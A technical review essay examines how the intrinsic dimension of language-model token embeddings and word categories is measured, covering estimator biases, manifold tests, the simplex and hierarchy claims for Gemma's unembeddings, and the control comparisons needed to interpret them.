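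On smoother data, the estimate can instead rise with sample size. Capelli (2026), in *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates*, used simulations of a small molecule whose shape depends on 24 variables. TwoNN gave 7.6 for 100 configurations and 15.6 for 200,000. Capelli shows that in a smooth cloud of dimension $d$, the leading error shrinks as $N^{-2/d}$, where $N$ is the number of points. For $d=24$ that is $N^{-1/12}$, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many points. Noise adds an error that grows with sample size. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* likewise found that, on noisy data, TwoNN estimates went from too low to too high as points were added. No general correction makes an estimate from 200 words comparable with one from 50,000.

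### What to compare a cluster with

Quemy also divided each table into regions of at most 800 rows by repeatedly splitting it along random directions. He estimated each region's dimension using neighbours from the whole table. With the short rows removed, the typical region's estimate was within about 10% of the whole table's in every model. The regions were formed by geometry alone, without selecting rows for a shared meaning.

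A low dimension is therefore nothing special in a cluster of related words. If the animal names in Pythia-12B had a TwoNN dimension of 14, that would be far below the table's 5,120 coordinates, but TwoNN also gives 14 for the whole vocabulary without the shortest tenth of its rows, and about the same for an arbitrary region. A cluster's dimension should be compared with the vocabulary's rather than with the number of coordinates, using the same estimator, sample size and treatment of short rows.

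A control must also draw its neighbours from the same source as the set it is compared with. In the full table of Pythia-160M, the middle half of Quemy's regions had estimated dimensions between 13 and 16, while the estimate for 1,000 random rows was 161. The regions have no more points than the random sample, but their points keep their neighbours from the full table. If a researcher measures 200 animal names using only the distances among those names, each control set should also have 200 tokens and use only the distances among them. One control can use random tokens, but these are scattered across the table, whereas animal names lie close together. A second control should therefore use compact groups, each containing an arbitrary token and its 199 nearest neighbours. Only a difference from the compact groups would suggest that the category has a special shape, beyond being a dense patch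 of vocabulary.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) includes a matched baseline of this sort, with a linear measure. For individual tokens in GPT2-medium, Lee and colleagues took the 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the principal components needed for 95% of the variance. The count was 508 around the number "56" and 577 around "police". When they instead took the nearest neighbours of random vectors in the same embedding table, the average count was 605. The count for "56" is 16% below this baseline, and the count for "police" is only 5% below it. Comparing the counts with GPT2-medium's 1,024 coordinates would make both reductions look much larger, at roughly half.

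## The dimension around a single token

A single dimension for a whole vocabulary is informative only if the dimension is about the same around every token. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) estimates the dimension around each token in four embedding tables and concludes that it varies too much for any of the tables to be a manifold. The paper also suggests that the geometry is irregular around certain tokens because they have several meanings.

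### Reading dimension from a slope

The test relies on how quickly a token gains neighbours as the radius around it grows. For one token, Robinson and colleagues compute the distance to every other token in the table and count how many lie within each radius $r$. On a $d$-dimensional surface the count $N(r)$ grows as $r^d$, so

$$\log N(r)\approx \log c+d\log r,$$

where $c$ is a constant. A plot of log count against log radius is then a straight line with slope $d$. For GPT-2's token "#" the slope is about 53, which means that a radius 1.3% larger takes in twice as many neighbours.

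A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so the slope should stay constant as the radius grows. If the slope changes significantly (p < 0.001), Robinson and colleagues reject the manifold hypothesis at that token.

They also test a weaker hypothesis that lets the slope fall. Suppose the points fill a long, narrow strip of paper. A growing ball gains points in two dimensions while it is smaller than the strip's width, but after that it gains them only along the strip, so the slope drops from two to one. The strip is a simple fibre bundle, which is a base shape (here the strip's length) with a copy of the same small shape (its width) attached at every point. A low-dimensional surface blurred by the same kind of noise everywhere would also be a fibre bundle. In a fibre bundle the slope can only fall as the radius grows, so a significant rise counts against both hypotheses.

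Both tests assume that the surface does not curve too sharply. Robinson and colleagues chose the largest radius to test by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If that radius is too large, a rejection may only mean that the surface curves sharply near the token.

Uneven density can also change the slope. In an earlier paper, *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) explain that a count of neighbours can stand in for a volume if tokens are spread about evenly over the surface. Suppose instead that a token on a flat, two-dimensional sheet has 100 neighbours within distance 1, and that beyond this distance the sheet is ten times as crowded. The count at radius 1.1 is then $100+1000\,(1.1^2-1)=310$. The slope between the two radii averages about 12, although the sheet has only two dimensions. Vocabularies contain crowded areas,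 such as the tokens for numbers, so a change of slope near one of them need not reflect a change of dimension.

### Results for four models

Robinson and colleagues estimated one slope at small radii and another at larger radii, and ran the tests on every token.

| Model | Tokens | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius | Rejections, manifold | Rejections, fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
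| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 389 | 14 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 48 | 6 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 108 | 5 | 54 | 0 |

The small-radius estimates vary widely within most of the models. In GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a dimension of 20 or less, and another quarter have 531 or more. At the median dimension of 389, increasing the radius by 0.18% doubles the number of neighbours. In Llemma, a model for mathematics, the median and both quartiles equal the nominal dimension of 4,096, which looks more like a ceiling in the calculation than a measurement. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) interprets the pattern in Llemma as a low-dimensional surface thickened at short range by a high-dimensional sphere.

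Robinson and colleagues conclude that no table is a manifold as a whole, because the local dimension varies so much. They also conclude, from different evidence, that some individual tokens are irregular points, and that a model's responses will probably be less stable when a prompt contains one. They support this prediction with a mathematical argument and leave testing it experimentally to future work.

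The evidence for irregular tokens is weaker than the tiny p-values suggest. The tests reject regularity for about one token in a thousand, which is the rate of false rejections expected at a threshold of 0.001. If every token were regular and tested once, chance would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and about 32 each in Llemma and Mistral. The tests produced 68, 54, 33 and 40, respectively. Robinson and colleagues state that they corrected the smallest p-value for each model for multiple testing, but it is unclear whether they also corrected the threshold for individual tokens. If they did not, most of the rejections could be false. Seven rejections across the four models survive a Bonferroni correction, which divides a threshold of 0.05 by the number of tokens tested. These include "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2 and "clojure" in Llemma.

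### Words with several meanings

The idea that ambiguity produces irregular points comes from work on older word vectors. *Topology of Word Embeddings* (Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius, 2020) starts from an imagined space of meanings, in which "mole" the birthmark and "mole" the spy are different points. The word's single vector should be close to the neighbours of both meanings, so the word space is the meaning space with the points for each ambiguous word glued together. Even if the meaning space is a manifold, the word space is pinched at "mole", where separate patches touch only at the word itself.

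To detect such patches, Jakubowski and colleagues took a word's 50 nearest neighbours, kept only their directions from the word, and calculated a score that rises when the directions fall into well-separated groups. They trained their own FastText vectors. For 100 nouns and verbs, the score correlated at 0.42 with the number of meanings that people had distinguished. For 62,049 words, the correlation was only 0.09 with the number of senses in WordNet, a large lexical database. Jakubowski and colleagues attribute the drop partly to WordNet's very fine distinctions and partly to poorer vectors for words outside the set of 100. With ten neighbours instead of 50, the correlation for the 100 words was zero.

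Frequency is an unlikely alternative explanation, even though common words tend to have more meanings. Jakubowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.006 between score and frequency over all 127,151 words. However, a correlation with raw counts could miss a relationship with their logarithm. Density is an unlikely explanation too, because the score ignores how far away the neighbours are. But the score also rises when the directions are widely scattered without forming groups, so it does not measure ambiguity alone.

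This theory does not generally predict the change of slope that Robinson and colleagues test for. Suppose a word has three meanings, each with its own $d$-dimensional patch. The number of neighbours within radius $r$ is three times $c\,r^d$, which raises the line on the log plot but leaves its slope at $d$. The slope changes only if the patches differ in dimension. If one patch has dimension two and another has dimension five, the count is a sum of terms in $r^2$ and $r^5$, and the slope can rise from two towards five as the radius grows. The test would therefore miss many ambiguous words even if the theory were right.

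Robinson and colleagues give two reasons for the link with ambiguity. First, they say that the fibre-bundle hypothesis fails more often at larger radii. Llemma has one rejection at larger radii and none at small radii, and Mistral has two and one, but GPT-2 has seven and 12. Across all four models there are 10 rejections at larger radii and 13 at small radii, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern. Second, they give examples of tokens that violate the hypothesis. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, "wins" can also begin "winsome", and the fragment "aunder" can complete "launder", which applies to both clothes and money.

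They do not compare these examples with tokens that passed the test, and that comparison is essential because many English words can be both noun and verb. Of the 23 tokens that violate the fibre-bundle hypothesis, about half, such as "rodu", "ney" and "hedon", are not ordinary English words. Others, such as "laughable", "nuance" and "donor", have essentially one meaning. The longer lists of tokens that failed the manifold test include "kind" and "fry", but none of the standard examples of ambiguity, such as "bank", "spring" and "bat".

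Llemma and Mistral provide a better check because they have the same vocabulary. If a word's meanings made its neighbourhood irregular, many of the same tokens should be irregular in both models. But the two lists of irregular tokens share none, apart from a few foreign characters that the lists do not print. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that the irregularities depend on how each model was trained. Chance rejections would also produce lists that don't overlap.

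Their description of the rejected tokens by form is also unreliable. They write that in GPT-2 these tokens can appear only at the beginning of a word, but their list marks just 45 of the 68 that way. That share would be meaningful only if it exceeded the share of such tokens in the whole vocabulary. They describe the Pythia tokens as nearly all fragments or meaningless strings, but more than half are whole words or names, including "psychotic", "chairman" and "Austria".

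There is therefore no good evidence that ambiguous words are over-represented among the rejected words. A proper test would match each rejected whole word with unrejected words of similar frequency and compare how many meanings they have. Without the matching, a difference in frequency could easily look like a difference in ambiguity.

### The same test without the short rows

Quemy ran the released version of the test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after deleting the shortest tenth of the rows. At small radii, the median dimension fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. His starting value of 507 differs from the published 389, which he attributes to his sample of tokens and his use of the code's default range of distances.

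The same deletion barely changed the estimate for GPT-2's table as a whole, because that estimate was a harmonic mean, which depends mainly on low values. The median fell much more because it can be very high when short rows inflate the estimates of most tokens.

The rerun undermines the claim that GPT-2 tokens typically have hundreds of dimensions at short range. It also removes much of the variation from which Robinson and colleagues inferred that the table cannot be a manifold, though some may remain, since Quemy reports only the median and the share of very high values. At larger radii, the median slope rose slightly after the deletion, from 46 to 57, so the typical dimension is no longer higher at short range than at long range. Quemy did not repeat the test on the other three models, and Llemma's uniform 4,096 is still unexplained.

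The deletion left the results at larger radii mostly unchanged, presumably because a token's more distant neighbours were never short rows. It also hardly changed the number of rejections, which fell from three of the 4,000 tokens to two. Quemy treats these tokens as real exceptions that he cannot explain. However, a threshold of 0.001 would produce about four false rejections among 4,000 tokens, so the remaining rejections do little to confirm that these tokens are irregular.

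The correction helps one part of the original case. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for almost any choice of a transformer's weights, irregularities in the table carry over to the output if the number of output tokens is greater than $2wd/\ell$ and at most $w$. Here $w$ is the number of tokens the model can read at once, $\ell$ is the nominal dimension, and $d$ is the dimension of a manifold that contains every token. GPT-2 has $w=1{,}024$ and $\ell=768$. With $d=389$, this requires at least 1,038 output tokens, more than the 1,024 allowed, but with $d=41$ it requires only 110. However, a median is a poor choice for $d$, because a manifold that contains every token must have at least the highest local dimension in the table. The theorem also applies only if the table has real irregularities, which is in doubt.

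Token frequency may account for some of the original variation. In a separate measurement with the Levina–Bickel estimator and 20 neighbours, Quemy found that 54% of the longest quarter of GPT-2's rows had a dimension above 300, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter. Long rows in GPT-2 tend to belong to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.46 between a row's length and the logarithm of its token's count in a Wikipedia corpus. A rare token is therefore more likely to have an inflated dimension, regardless of its meaning.

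This affects Robinson and colleagues' 2024 finding that the median dimension is 15.8 for the 1,694 GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and 498 for all the others. Many number tokens are similar to one another, so their nearest neighbours are usually other numbers, and the short rows do not inflate their estimates as they do for most other tokens. A typical dimension of about 41 after the deletion suggests that the real difference is closer to threefold than thirtyfold, although the two studies used different ranges of distance. The 2024 paper also reports, without controlling for frequency, that low-dimensional tokens without digits are mostly whole words, many of them related to dates and current events, and that word fragments become more common as the dimension rises.

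### Tokens with coherent neighbours

Lee and colleagues also compared local dimension with meaning, using their count of principal components among a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours. They picked GPT2-medium tokens with various local dimensions and judged by eye whether each token's closest neighbours belonged together.

At the low end, the neighbours of "56" (508 components) are other two-digit numbers, those of "police" (577) include "cops" and "NYPD", and those of "Nissan" (599) are other car makers. Some tokens in the middle have neighbours with similar spelling. For example, "Z" (616) is close to "zig" and "zipper". At the high end, the neighbours of "ussed" (633) and "oit" (635) have no obvious connection. The trend held when Lee and colleagues used 500 or 2,000 neighbours and when they lowered the variance threshold from 95% to 80% or 90%.

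The baseline of 605 components came from random vectors in the real table. A second control, which took both the points and their neighbours from an artificial Gaussian cloud, gave 611. Coherent groups tend to fall below these values and incoherent ones above, but the division is rough. For example, "Pharma" is above both controls, at 613, although its neighbours include "Drug" and "Doctors".

The Gaussian control also shows that the absolute counts are poor measures of dimension. A Gaussian cloud with 1,024 coordinates has equal variance in every direction, so with unlimited points it would take 973 components to explain 95% of the variance. The count is only 611 because 1,200 points are too few to measure so many directions evenly. The counts that Lee and colleagues list all lie between 508 and 635, fairly close to both controls. These differences are too small to support their broader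 conclusion that token embeddings lie on a low-dimensional manifold.

The size of a category may affect the dimension around a token as much as the category's coherence does. GPT-2's vocabulary has 1,694 number tokens, so most of the 1,200 neighbours of "56" could be numbers. There are far fewer than 1,200 car makers, so nearly all the neighbours of "Nissan" must be other kinds of words. The dimension around "Nissan" therefore mostly reflects those other words, even though its dozen closest neighbours all belong to one category.

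Token frequency could also produce the pattern. The same odd fragments recur among the neighbours of incoherent tokens. For example, "acial" and "ussed" are close to both "mathemat" and "acebook". These fragments are probably rare, and a token that seldom appears in training may keep an almost random position. It would then have both a high local dimension and unrelated neighbours, without either causing the other. Lee and colleagues did not control for frequency, and they leave open what determines a token's dimension.

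Token frequency could also explain the agreement between models. Lee and colleagues measured the dimension around 500 tokens in several models from each of three families, then correlated the results within each family. The correlations were often high for GPT-2 and Llama 3 and low for Gemma 2, so the differences between tokens in the first two families are unlikely to be just measurement noise. But models within a family share a vocabulary and, as Lee and colleagues assume, much of their training data, so a token that is rare for one is probably rare for the others. Shared frequencies would produce correlated dimensions even if meaning played no part.

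### Local dimension during training

All these results concern embedding tables. Jakubowski and colleagues expected ambiguity to have less effect on vectors that vary with context, as hidden states do. In *Less is More*, Ruppik, von Rohrscheidt and colleagues (2025) measured local dimension in hidden states, though their purpose was to follow how it changes as a model learns.

For their main experiments, they passed 7,000 texts through a model and sampled 60,000 token vectors from its last layer. They applied TwoNN separately to each vector's 128 nearest neighbours in the sample and averaged the results. They first used RoBERTa, a model with 768 coordinates per vector that learns by filling in hidden words, and fine-tuned it on a collection of dialogues called MultiWOZ. On dialogues held out from the fine-tuning, the local dimensions fell by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and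 Wikipedia text, they shifted by only 0.08 and 0.10.

Ruppik and colleagues then compared local dimension with performance on three tasks. In the first, they trained a small model to add modulo 197, using a portion of the possible sums. In every run, its accuracy on those sums quickly became almost perfect, but it solved new ones only if the training portion was large enough. In the runs where it succeeded, the mean local dimension rose at first and then dropped as accuracy on new sums began to improve. When the training portion was 10% or 15%, the dimension rose and stayed high. They calculated the dimension from the training data alone, yet it distinguished the runs that succeeded on new sums from those that failed, which training accuracy could not do. They describe the drop as a predictor, although it coincided with the improvement and did not clearly precede it.

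In the second task, a model tracked what a user wanted throughout a dialogue. Its validation loss stopped improving after about 7,500 training batches, but its accuracy kept rising and the mean local dimension kept falling until both levelled off at about 25,000 batches.

The third task was to recognise emotions in dialogue. The dimension fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first pass through the data, then climbed to about 8 while validation loss increased. As the dimension rose, one average of the validation scores declined, but another, which gives rare emotions equal weight, improved before levelling off.

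Token frequency is a poor explanation for the effect of fine-tuning, because *Less is More* compares the same tokens in the same texts before and after fine-tuning. Density is harder to rule out, because fine-tuning may pull some vectors into tight clumps, which would violate TwoNN's assumption of an even spread. Random scatter also affects the estimate. When Ruppik and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate, the estimated dimension changed by more than one. Part of the fall from 9.94 to 7.25 could therefore reflect a reduction in fine scatter rather than in the number of underlying variables.

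Ruppik and colleagues acknowledge the assumption about density but consider it secondary, because they are interested in changes rather than absolute values. That answer works only if the error stays constant during training. They found that the mean settled quickly as they enlarged the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 vectors. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but this does not show whether dimension or density changed. They leave the connection between a token's meaning and its local dimension to future work.

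## Small word categories compared with random vectors

The measurements of embedding tables and single tokens used hundreds or thousands of vectors. A word category usually has far fewer members, so the number of words limits its measured dimension. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, 20 animal words span at most 19 dimensions around their mean, as do any other 20 words.

### How a small sample lowers the participation ratio

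The participation ratio has the same ceiling of 19, and random vectors come very close to it. For Gaussian points, a short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of the distribution from which the words come, and let $D=(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2/\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ be its true participation ratio, where the trace $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of the eigenvalues. Start with $n$ independent points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ from a distribution with a known mean of zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues of their sample covariance $S$ is the average squared inner product over all $n^2$ pairs, including the pairing of each point with itself:

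$$\operatorname{tr}(S^2)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)^2.$$

Two different points contribute $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ on average. A point paired with itself contributes its length to the fourth power, which averages $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2+2\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ and is far larger. There are $n(n-1)$ pairs of the first sort and $n$ of the second, so the expected value of $\operatorname{tr}(S^2)$ is

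$$\left(1+\frac1n\right)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)+\frac1n(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2.$$

Dividing by $(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2$ gives

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}}\approx\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac1D+\frac1n.$$

Subtracting the sample mean from $N$ Gaussian points gives them the same covariance statistics as $N-1$ points with a known mean, so $n=19$ for 20 words.

The formula is approximate because it divides by the true squared trace, while a sample's participation ratio is calculated with the sample's squared trace. The sample's squared trace is larger on average by a factor of $1+2/(nD)$, which is a difference of 0.3% for $n=19$ and $D=34$. The error is larger when $D$ is very small. For points on a line, the participation ratio is exactly 1 in any sample, but the formula gives 0.90.

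| True participation ratio | Expected from 20 words | Expected from 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 34 | 12.0 | 28.9 |
| 100 | 15.8 | 66 |
| 4,096 (pure noise) | 18.9 | 190 |

A participation ratio of 12 for 20 animal words therefore suggests a true value of about 34. The sample ratio of 12 should be compared with 19, the ratio for pure noise. Near the ceiling, small differences in the sample ratio correspond to large differences in the true value. A sample ratio of 15 implies a true value of 75, and 17 implies 170.

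In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive a closely related rule for a table of $P$ stimuli and $Q$ neurons, $1/\mathrm{PR}_{\text{sample}}\approx 1/P+1/Q+1/D$. It holds when $P$, $Q$ and $D$ are all large and the rows and columns have uniform lengths. The $1/Q$ term accounts for unrecorded neurons. It hardly matters for word vectors, because the researcher has all 4,096 coordinates.

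Their estimator leaves out the terms that cause the bias by averaging only over combinations of different stimuli, so no point is paired with itself. It can return an estimate of 34 from 20 words, even though the words span only 19 dimensions. It also needs much weaker assumptions than the Gaussian formula, which is inaccurate when the vectors vary in length. If the squared lengths of random vectors vary by 20% around their mean, the participation ratio of 20 of them falls from 18.9 to about 18.2, and the Gaussian formula would then estimate a true value of roughly 450. Even the better estimator assumes that the words are a random draw from a larger population, which is doubtful if they are the first 20 animals a researcher thinks of. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) addresses the same bias by splitting the data into disjoint halves and computing the ratio from the covariance between them.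 It describes the bias as worst where the true dimension is highest.

### Categories as simplices

Some researchers have made more specific claims about a category's shape than that its dimension is low. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made the best-known ones in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied the unembedding matrix of Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 rows of 2,048 coordinates.

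They first whiten the matrix by subtracting the mean row and rescaling the space so that every direction has variance 1. In earlier work they had argued that whitening makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, such as a person's sex and the language of the text. Whitening also erases any low linear dimension the vocabulary had, because it makes all 2,048 eigenvalues equal. The participation ratio of the whitened matrix is therefore 2,048 whatever the model learned.

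Next, they assign one vector to each attribute, such as *mammal*. They collect the tokens that have the attribute and use linear discriminant analysis to find a direction along which those tokens have similar projections, far from zero. They then scale this vector so that its inner product with a token that has the attribute, divided by the vector's squared length, averages 1. According to their first theorem, a vector $\ell_w$ that represents an attribute properly has the same inner product with every token that has the attribute, and zero with every other token. Adding $\ell_{\text{mammal}}$ to the model's final hidden state should then make mammal words more probable without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat", or between "car" and "train".

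A category in their sense is a set of $k$ such attributes, for example *mammal*, *bird*, *fish* and *reptile*. They prove that if the model can produce every possible set of probabilities for the $k$ attributes, the $k$ vectors are the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to any number of dimensions. If three attribute vectors lay on one line, no movement along that line could make the third attribute more probable without changing the odds between the first two. The three vectors must therefore form a triangle, where movement perpendicular to one side changes the probability of the attribute at the opposite corner but not the odds between the other two. The same argument applies to each further attribute, so $k$ attributes require $k-1$ dimensions, one for each probability that can vary independently.

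A simplex is the highest-dimensional shape that $k$ points can form, so under the theorem's condition a category of $k$ words can't have fewer than $k-1$ dimensions. *Mammal*, *bird*, *fish* and *reptile* span three dimensions because there are four of them, just as 20 arbitrary words span 19. The condition also doesn't separate natural categories from unnatural ones. Park and colleagues give {dog, sandwich, running} as an unnatural category, but a model can presumably produce any mixture of those three words too, so they would form a triangle.

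### Hierarchies as right angles

The result on hierarchies concerns attributes that contain others. Every mammal is an animal, so adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ should not change the odds of a mammal against other animals. Park and colleagues derive from this that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp \ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

The vector for *mammal* is therefore the vector for *animal* plus a perpendicular part that sets mammals apart from other animals. By the same reasoning, the difference between *bird* and *mammal* is perpendicular to the difference between *animal* and *plant*. Each level of the hierarchy has its own directions, and the vectors for two categories with the same parent, such as *bird* and *mammal*, both include the parent's vector.

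The tests covered 957 categories from WordNet, 593 of nouns and 364 of verbs, and the noun analysis was repeated on LLaMA-3-8B. In Gemma, the cosine between a parent category's vector and the child-minus-parent difference was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, but not without whitening.

In another test, they added a vector for the contrast between *plant* and *animal* and calculated the effect on the logits, the scores from which the model derives its probabilities. The difference in logits between an animal word and a plant word rose by 5.1 on average, while the difference between a reptile word and a mammal word changed by −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The change is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two rows of the matrix, so it is the same for every prompt and does not test the model's behaviour. They also measured the effect on the same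 words they used to build the vector. The procedure chooses vectors that give all animal words similar inner products, so much of this result follows from the fitting.

### The same geometry from meaningless groups

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the right angles and simplices appear whether or not the categories mean anything. They ran Park and colleagues' published code on three kinds of control.

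Golechha and colleagues ran one control with six groups of emotion words. They expected joy words to have negative projections on the vector for *sadness*, because the two are opposites, but the projections were near zero. In another control, they made five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. The first included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and the second included "sandwich", "rainbow" and "monocle". These categories produced the same right angles as the animal categories and also formed a simplex. In the last control, they kept the animal categories but replaced Gemma's unembedding matrix with a random, untrained one, and got the same result. They conclude in their abstract that the findings are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

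The emotion control is the weakest of the three because its result agrees with the theory it was meant to challenge. By Park and colleagues' first theorem, every token that lacks an attribute should have a projection of zero, and joy words lack the attribute of sadness just as "toaster" does. The result does support a separate objection by Golechha and colleagues, that a vector for *sadness* is of little use for steering a model towards joy if joy does not lie in the opposite direction.

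The other two controls have a mathematical explanation, which Golechha and colleagues illustrate with a vocabulary of six letters in a space of six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues call *a*, *b* and *c* "bleggs" and the other letters "rubes", then assign one blegg to each of three subcategories, "lant", "nant" and "blip". The hierarchy relations hold exactly for these invented words. The published example mistakenly represents *blegg* by the sum $a+b+c$. With vectors of length 1, the inner product of *blegg* with *lant* minus *blegg* is then $1-3=-2$ instead of zero. The average $(a+b+c)/3$ has the length that Park and colleagues' scaling requires and gives $\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0$, so the correction doesn't change the conclusion.

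Gemma has far more tokens than coordinates, so its whitened vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues point out that the cosines between random vectors in $n$ dimensions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.022 for $n=2{,}048$. Whitening guarantees much the same thing even if the vectors are not random. The average squared inner product over all pairs of rows equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which after whitening is $n$, and the average squared length is also $n$. If the rows have equal lengths, the average squared cosine must be $n/n^2=1/n$. A typical pair of tokens is therefore nearly perpendicular whether or not the model has been trained. However, this fixes only the average, and a small fraction of pairs, such as those between animal names, can still be far from perpendicular.

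For the simplices, they argue that a random vector in a high-dimensional space almost never falls inside the shape spanned by a few others. It is enough to note that up to 2,049 random points in 2,048 dimensions form the corners of a simplex with probability 1, so finding that four animal categories form one is not evidence of anything specific to animals.

### Words left out of the estimate

In the version of their paper published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Park and colleagues address the objection that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, though they do not appear to have answered these critics by name. They use two controls, one better than the other.

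The first comparison replaces a category's parent with a random category. The cosine is then far from zero, and Park and colleagues infer that high-dimensional geometry alone does not produce the right angles. But they measure the cosine between the parent's vector $v$ and the difference $u-v$, where $u$ is the child's vector. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, that cosine is $-1/\sqrt2$, or −0.71, so unrelated categories will fail to give a right angle. A true parent's word list, unlike a random category's, includes the child's words, and this overlap can produce a right angle whatever the words mean.

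They prove this themselves in an appendix. In the proof, each word has a random vector of length 1, all these vectors are perpendicular, and each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the child category has $N_c$ words and the parent has $N_p$, including all of the child's, then the inner product of the two averages is $1/N_p$, which is also the squared length of the parent's average. The parent's vector is therefore perpendicular to the child's vector minus the parent's, whichever words the categories contain.

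In their second control, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. On the full word lists, both the real and the shuffled vectors gave cosines near zero, which supports the critics. They then estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the parent's list no longer included all of the child's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

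The shift occurs because, with random vectors, the parent's squared length rises to $1/(0.7N_p)$ when it averages fewer words, while the inner product between the two averages stays at about $1/N_p$. The child's projection on the parent therefore falls short, and the cosine is −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many. The real table has no shortfall, so mammal words missing from the parent's sample must still have had the right projection on the vector for *animal*, which random vectors would not have.

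A more direct test gave the same result. For each category, Park and colleagues estimated the vector from 70% of the words and calculated the projections of the remaining 30%. On average, these projections were close to 1, while those of random words were close to 0. After shuffling, the projections of the held-out words were also close to 0. Held-out words were necessary because a vector can fit the words used to estimate it even if they are unrelated. For example, for almost any 100 tokens in a space with 2,048 coordinates, some vector has an inner product of exactly 1 with each of them.

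Categories with the same parent provide further evidence. Their vectors have substantial cosine similarities in the real table, and shuffling removes these similarities except between categories whose word lists overlap.

Golechha and colleagues are correct about the simplices and about right angles on full word lists, but wrong to call everything trivial. Their plots for random categories show the same words that they used to define the vectors. A reader's comment under their post makes this point about both sides' figures and asks why such a figure would ever look different. The criticism does not undermine the results on held-out words, though some of that success may come from closely related word forms instead of from the category. WordNet's lists include plurals, so unless the split keeps the forms of a word together, "dog" may help to estimate a vector that then succeeds on "dogs".

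The held-out results also do not require the theory's exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical pattern from how often words appear near one another in text. In word2vec vectors, the first principal components separate the large branches of a WordNet subtree and later ones separate the smaller branches. The same pattern appears in language models. On this account, the hierarchy in the geometry is real and robust, but perpendicular concept directions do not produce it.

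All of Park and colleagues' evidence comes from single-token words in the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that this excludes multi-word names, such as Babe Ruth in the category "baseball player", and studies hierarchies of such names in the middle layers.

### Swapping the labels

The dimension of a set of vectors cannot by itself be evidence about meaning, because it does not depend on which word each vector belongs to. Suppose the labels of the 20 animal vectors are shuffled, so that the vector for "dog" now belongs to "heron" and the vector for "heron" to "horse". The covariance matrix is computed without the labels, so its eigenvalues stay the same, and so do the participation ratio and the number of components needed for 90% of variance. TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator use only the distances between vectors, which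 also stay the same. Likewise, randomly reassigning a whole vocabulary's vectors to its tokens would ruin the model but leave the dimension of the embedding table unchanged.

Meaning can affect the measured dimension only by determining which vectors are chosen. Shuffling the labels across the entire vocabulary gives a different set of 20 "animal" vectors, which may have a different dimension. The participation ratio of 20 animal words, say 12, can therefore be evidence about meaning only when it is compared with the ratio for 20 other words. The same is true of the category clouds in theories of learning from a few examples.

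Even the comparison with random vectors misses much of what defines a category, because a category can be very distinct and still have the same dimension as a random set of words. If every animal vector were the sum of one large part common to all animals and independent noise, the common part would make the animals easy to identify. But the researcher removes that part by subtracting the mean before computing the dimension, and the remaining noise gives 20 words a participation ratio of about 19. The successful tests of Park and colleagues depend on such a common part.

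### Controls that can fail

The most direct control is to draw many random sets of 20 words from the same embedding table, apply the same measure to each, and compare their scores with the animal words' score. If 3 of 999 random sets score as low as the animal words, the probability of so low a score by chance is about $(3+1)/(999+1)$, or 0.4%. Because the sets are all the same size, this comparison avoids the sample-size bias that a comparison with the whole vocabulary would have.

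The random words should also match the animal words in frequency and form. If half the animal words are singular and half plural, that difference may dominate the variance and lower the participation ratio. If the control words were all singular, the lower ratio would look like a property of animals.

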